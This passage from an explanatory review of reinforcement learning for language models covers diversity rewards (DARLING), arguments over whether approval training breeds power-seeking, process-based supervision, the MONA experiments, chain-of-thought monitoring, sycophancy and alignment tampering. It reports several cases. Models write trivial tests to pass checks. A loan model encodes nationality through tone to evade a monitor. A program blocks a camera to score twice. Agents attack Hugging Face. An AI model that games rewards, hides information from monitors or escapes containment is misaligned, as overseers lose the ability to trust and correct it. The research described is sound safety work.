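with the second factor scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the two are multiplied, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem earns nothing, however original it is. The cost is a classifier to train and run, with 28 pairs to compare in each group of eight.

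Multiplying can also penalise good solutions. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct by the same method, one is correct by another, and one is wrong in its own way. Without further scaling, the six each receive a reward of 2/7, or 0.29, the unusual correct attempt receives 1, and the wrong one receives 0. The six are below the average of 0.34, so training makes the common correct method less likely. If all eight attempts use one correct method, they all receive 0 and the problem provides no training signal.

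For mathematics, the researchers trained the classifier on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's judgements of whether two solutions were equivalent. This is the closest any of these studies comes to rewarding variety of method, though what counts as a different method depends on Llama's judgements. They also tried rewarding variety of wording, measured by the share of four-token sequences that appear in no other response. The table shows averages over four competition tests for Qwen3-4B-Base.

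| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Correctness × variety of wording | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |

DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@k, with the largest gains at large k. For Qwen3-14B-Base, it beat GRPO by 1.9 points at pass@1 and 10.2 at pass@128. Rewarding varied wording lowered pass@1 because the policy learned to switch languages or comment on the problem's difficulty, which produced new word sequences without new mathematics.

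### Variety with a learned reward model

Li and colleagues also tested DARLING on open-ended requests, where a learned reward model scored quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores and the number of responses with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Distinct responses |
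|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| DARLING with that division | 51.6 | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |

GRPO more than halved the variety of responses, so narrowing also happens with learned rewards. DARLING prevented this narrowing and scored higher for quality. In the paper's main comparison, it leads GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval. DARLING skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that amplifies small, noisy differences between scores. When GRPO skips it too, the lead shrinks to 2.6 points. DARLING's responses are still more varied, but its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so the benchmark measures something very close to what training rewarded.

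Variety can conflict with the request. In one example, a user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet and says they don't need to hear the reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it names three different shops in four attempts but justifies each choice at length.

Methods that work on mathematics may not work as well on open-ended prompts. The GRPO variant that rewards improbable responses, which did well in the AIME comparison, increased variety on these prompts but scored 3 to 4 points below ordinary GRPO on AlpacaEval. A learned reward model may also overrate unusual responses. Tuyls and colleagues leave exploration without verifiable rewards to future work and name reward hacking as one of the problems to solve.

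DARLING's open-ended experiments show that a learned reward model can be combined with a reward for varied responses. They don't test whether this makes the reasoning behind those responses more varied, because the Llama models they used weren't trained to write a separate reasoning trace.

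## What the training signal means for human oversight

People oversee a model partly by judging what it writes, and training shapes the model's behaviour to fit those judgements. The more a model explores, the more important it is that the judge notices faults. Researchers disagree about how serious unnoticed faults could become. Some expect little worse than flattery and overconfident claims, while others worry about power-seeking, in which a model gains money, influence or access to computers because these help with almost any goal.

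### Whether approval can teach a model to seek power

An argument from 2024 holds that DPO and RLHF encourage flattering or deceptive responses but not hidden power-seeking. It has three premises:

1. Raters reward a response according to what they expect to happen if someone acts on it. What actually happens later doesn't affect the reward.
2. A complicated plan is extremely unlikely to appear by chance, so a model can learn one only if training rewards partial progress.
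3. Raters would recognise the early steps of a harmful plan and wouldn't reward them.

Suppose a model gives investment advice that sounds profitable but loses money. If a rater believes the advice, they will reward it, so training can make persuasive bad advice more common. But the advice only has to convince the rater until they rate it. If the model somehow profited from the advice afterwards, it would get no reward for doing so, and training wouldn't reinforce that behaviour.

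Premise 1 is accurate for the original form of offline DPO, where a person reads both responses. In most online training, a reward model scores responses that no person has read, and it may score highly a response that people would reject. This adds scoring errors, but the reward still depends on the text and not on its consequences.

Premise 2 is weaker. In the earlier example of a problem that needs five unusual decisions, each decision could become more common because it helps on easier problems. Skill in planning and persuasion could spread in the same way, through ordinary requests where raters have good reason to reward it. The model has also learned from a lot of text about people scheming for power, so it wouldn't have to discover such plans by chance. Defenders of the argument claim only that preference training doesn't favour power-seeking, and accept that it may fail to remove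 power-seeking that came from elsewhere.

Premise 3 depends on how well raters understand what they read. A harmful step that they miss earns a reward only if it makes the response look better. Raters also tend to make consistent mistakes, such as overrating confident answers, and a model can exploit these without any long-term plan. We should therefore expect simple forms of deception to emerge first during training, though this doesn't rule out worse forms later.

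Premises 2 and 3 are safer to assume for offline training, because a fixed dataset limits which steps training can reinforce directly. In an online loop, a harmful step that the judge misses becomes more common. The policy then produces variations on that step, and the judge may reward one that is more harmful. Gradual escalation is therefore more plausible online, although the judge also gets more chances to detect it.

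### Where the argument stops applying

Critics reply that training strengthens whatever computation produced a response, not just the response. Suppose a model can answer a question either by working out what is true or by working out what the rater will like. On easy questions, both methods give the same answer and earn the same reward. The formula for the ideal policy then leaves the odds between them unchanged, so the reward doesn't remove the second method. On questions that the rater gets wrong, working out what the rater will like earns more reward, and training favours it.

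The argument is also less convincing for models that reason at length before they respond. If a model works for six hours on notes nobody reads and then writes one message, raters can judge the message but can't recognise a harmful plan in the notes. Training rewards skilful planning whenever it improves the message. Such a model might do something harmful for the first time after training, when raters have had no chance to penalise it. Defenders answer that a model can earn good ratings in many simpler ways, so training needn't produce long-term goals. That is a claim about which solutions training tends to find, and no experiment in the debate tested it.

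Premise 1 fails altogether when the reward depends on outcomes. A unit test rewards code that passes, even if a person would have rejected how it passes. As tasks become too complex for people to judge by reading, developers will probably rely more on outcomes, perhaps in simulations. Many of the reasoning models described above were already trained partly on verifiable rewards, and the 2024 argument doesn't cover that part of their training.

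The kind of misbehaviour to expect therefore depends on where the training signal comes from:

| Source of the signal | Misbehaviour it tends to encourage |
|---|---|
| Human text to imitate | The faults that people show in that text, such as spite or jealousy |
| Human approval | Flattery, and work that looks better than it is |
| An automatic check | Passing the check by means the developer would forbid |
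| Approval from a language model | Misleading the judge, especially on tasks too hard for it to assess |

This rule of thumb is drawn from well-known cases, and its categories overlap. Human raters, like language-model judges, often score work against written criteria. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may be an example of passing a check by forbidden means, but we can't tell from a single incident which part of training caused it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the attack that isolating highly capable models from outside systems isn't enough to contain them.

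### Approving a step before the model takes it

A developer can keep outcomes out of the reward even when a model acts in the world. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, examined a proposal of this kind by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. It works as follows:

1. The model thinks in isolation, with no way to contact anyone.
2. It proposes one step, such as sending a particular email.
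3. For a small share of proposals, an auditor judges the step before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses that judgement to update only what the model did since its previous step.

The method only prevents a proposal's consequences from affecting the reward. If an email happened to give the model access to another computer, training would never reinforce that success. Despite its name, the method doesn't require anyone to score the reasoning, so the model could think in private for five hours before each proposal.

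Byrnes agrees that this would stop training from gradually reinforcing unnoticed power-seeking. But the model could still learn to write proposals that look better than they are. It might also behave well throughout training and later pursue its own goal. He considers this a serious risk if the model thinks a lot between proposals.

His stronger objection is about lost capability. Suppose a model designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This could be the most useful question in the project, but to tell it apart from thousands of similar ones, the auditor would need nearly as much knowledge of the design as the model has. The auditor also can't check what the model is unsure about. If the model proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard to settle a doubt, it may already have the answer.

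Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could achieve anything significant. But he assumes that advanced AI will learn more like a human brain than like today's language models, and he says that people who expect otherwise may reach a different conclusion.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this approach into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step i with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

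r_i + γ · r_(i+1) + γ² · r_(i+2) + …

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA credits the step with

r_i + a_i

where a_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing them. Thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making its next step easier.

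Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, including some with the same expected output. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The set-up was artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

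In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. In one case, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the difference in tone conveyed the applicant's nationality to the next step. The score of the model trained with MONA barely changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because the model still conveyed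 nationality indirectly in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality.

The last experiment used a simple program that pushes blocks around a grid. Each block that falls into a hole earns 1 point, and a camera ends the game when it detects a falling block. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera and score twice, while the program trained with MONA pushed in a single block, as intended. When the overseer's estimates were very inaccurate, the MONA program had to plan a few steps further ahead to complete the task, but could do so without cheating.

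MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made each decision, and the result served as the approval for the rewritten application. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. Process rewards can have the same problem, because developers often label a step by how often continuations from it succeed. These labels give feedback on individual steps, but they still depend on outcomes, so they don't offer the same protection.

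MONA's main drawback is that it also rules out good strategies whose value an overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go-playing system AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A model trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, whereas an exploration bonus is meant to help a model find it. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the harm from reward hacking was still limited.

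MONA also can't correct a fault that occurs within one step. A reply to a single prompt is one step, so MONA would do nothing about flattery in ordinary DPO or RLHF. It is more relevant to agents that take many steps. These agents can learn faults that span several steps even when trained offline. If a developer labels whole sessions as better or worse, DPO reinforces every step of the better session, including an early one that made later checks easier to pass.

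### Bad reasoning behind an approved response

Scoring only the response can also reinforce bad reasoning in the trace that precedes it. Suppose a model reasons that the user is unlikely to check a reference, then invents one in its response. If that response is preferred, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the reasoning that led to the invention. A developer training offline can search the stored traces for such cases and remove them before training. Online training produces new traces at every update, so the developer would need an automated system to search them as they appear.

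A process reward could penalise this reasoning directly. However, grading traces can make them less candid, and developers use traces to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when its trace includes an intention to cheat than when the trace omits it. The company checks how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment.

OpenAI aims to avoid grading reasoning traces (chains of thought, or CoT) during reinforcement learning, but it hasn't always succeeded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases in which language models that helped set the reward had read the traces of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer assessed the evidence that this hadn't made OpenAI's models harder to monitor and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

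Developers who don't grade reasoning traces during training can still have people or other models read them for signs of trouble. But training may then reinforce some bad reasoning when the response looks good.

### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it more common. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the chance that the starting model agrees with it. Under the ideal policy, that chance changes by

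p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that agree, m₀ is the same average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.2 higher than every correction, and β is 0.1. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 76% of the time afterwards. A model that is confident of the facts, and so agreed only 1% of the time, will change much less, to about 7%.

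A few high-scoring responses can reverse the result when β is small. Suppose corrections all score 0.1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% score 1. Corrections have the higher average score, and at β = 1 training makes agreement rarer. At β = 0.1, the few agreeing responses that score 1 dominate m₁, and training makes agreement much more common.

With enough data, the learned rewards reflect how often raters prefer one response to another, not just which one the majority prefers. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of responses, each with one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In nine pairs, raters favour agreement 60% of the time, and in the tenth they favour it 1% of the time. If these preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward will be slightly higher for corrections, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild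 preferences in the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistake or an unjustified challenge, such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

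On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy, and choosing from more responses increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. The reward models thus favoured correcting the user on most prompts. Across all the prompts, though, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

The researchers also derive the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from rising. It subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief, whenever that amount is positive. In the example where agreeing responses score 0.2 higher, the penalty is 0.2. They haven't tested this correction in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as it can exploit a reward model's.

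Switching from online to offline training wouldn't remove the bias. DPO aims for the same ideal policy, so biased preference pairs push the model in the same direction. Online training adds the risk that the policy will discover rare responses that agree with the user and that the reward model scores very highly. Better labels would help in both cases. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters are most biased when they judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, because they may share the mistaken belief. If so, developers could reduce the bias by having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the responses, but the paper doesn't test this.

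### When the model's own responses distort the labels

Raters can also reinforce something they don't like if it usually appears in the better response. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this with a deliberately harmless example. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that included the word "AI" or a poor one that didn't.

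The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. In 41% of pairs, only the preferred response contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Pairs ranked by human raters showed a similar imbalance. When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

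Before training, 19% of the model's responses contained the word. After training with either DPO or PPO, nearly all of them did. DPO trained offline on pairs of responses that all came from the starting model, while PPO sampled new responses during training. The bias spread in both cases because the labels recorded which response was better but not why.

Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues used four public reward models that preferred responses without the word when the content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses still made the word more common, because the reward models correctly identified the better responses, which contained the word more often. The effect disappeared when responses with and without the word were about equally good. The same selection method also amplified more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion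 of particular brands and a model's statements in favour of its own continued existence.

The bias can also spread to other models through the data. The researchers trained reward models on the distorted pairs, then used those reward models to train two models that didn't have the bias built in. The word "AI" had appeared in 10.0% of Qwen3-4B's responses before this training and appeared in 21.4% afterwards. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share went up by 4 percentage points, to 15.0%. A developer who trains offline on a downloaded dataset could import a bias this way. In a separate test, the bias began to grow when only 5% of the pairs had it in the winning response but not the losing one.

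Collecting fresh labels helped gradually. The researchers repeatedly sampled new responses from the trained policy, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and retrained the reward model on the old and new pairs together. By the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly, because most new pairs had the word in both responses and so did not train the reward model to favour it. Response quality also improved more slowly. Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking showed a similar trade-off during PPO, as they either spread the bias or limited the gain in quality.

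Tampering can occur without intent if an unwanted feature is correlated with quality in the responses that raters compare. Training on a model's own responses often works best, but any such correlation already present in those responses can then affect training. Hahm and colleagues created the correlation deliberately, and whether ordinary training produces correlations strong enough to matter remains an open question.
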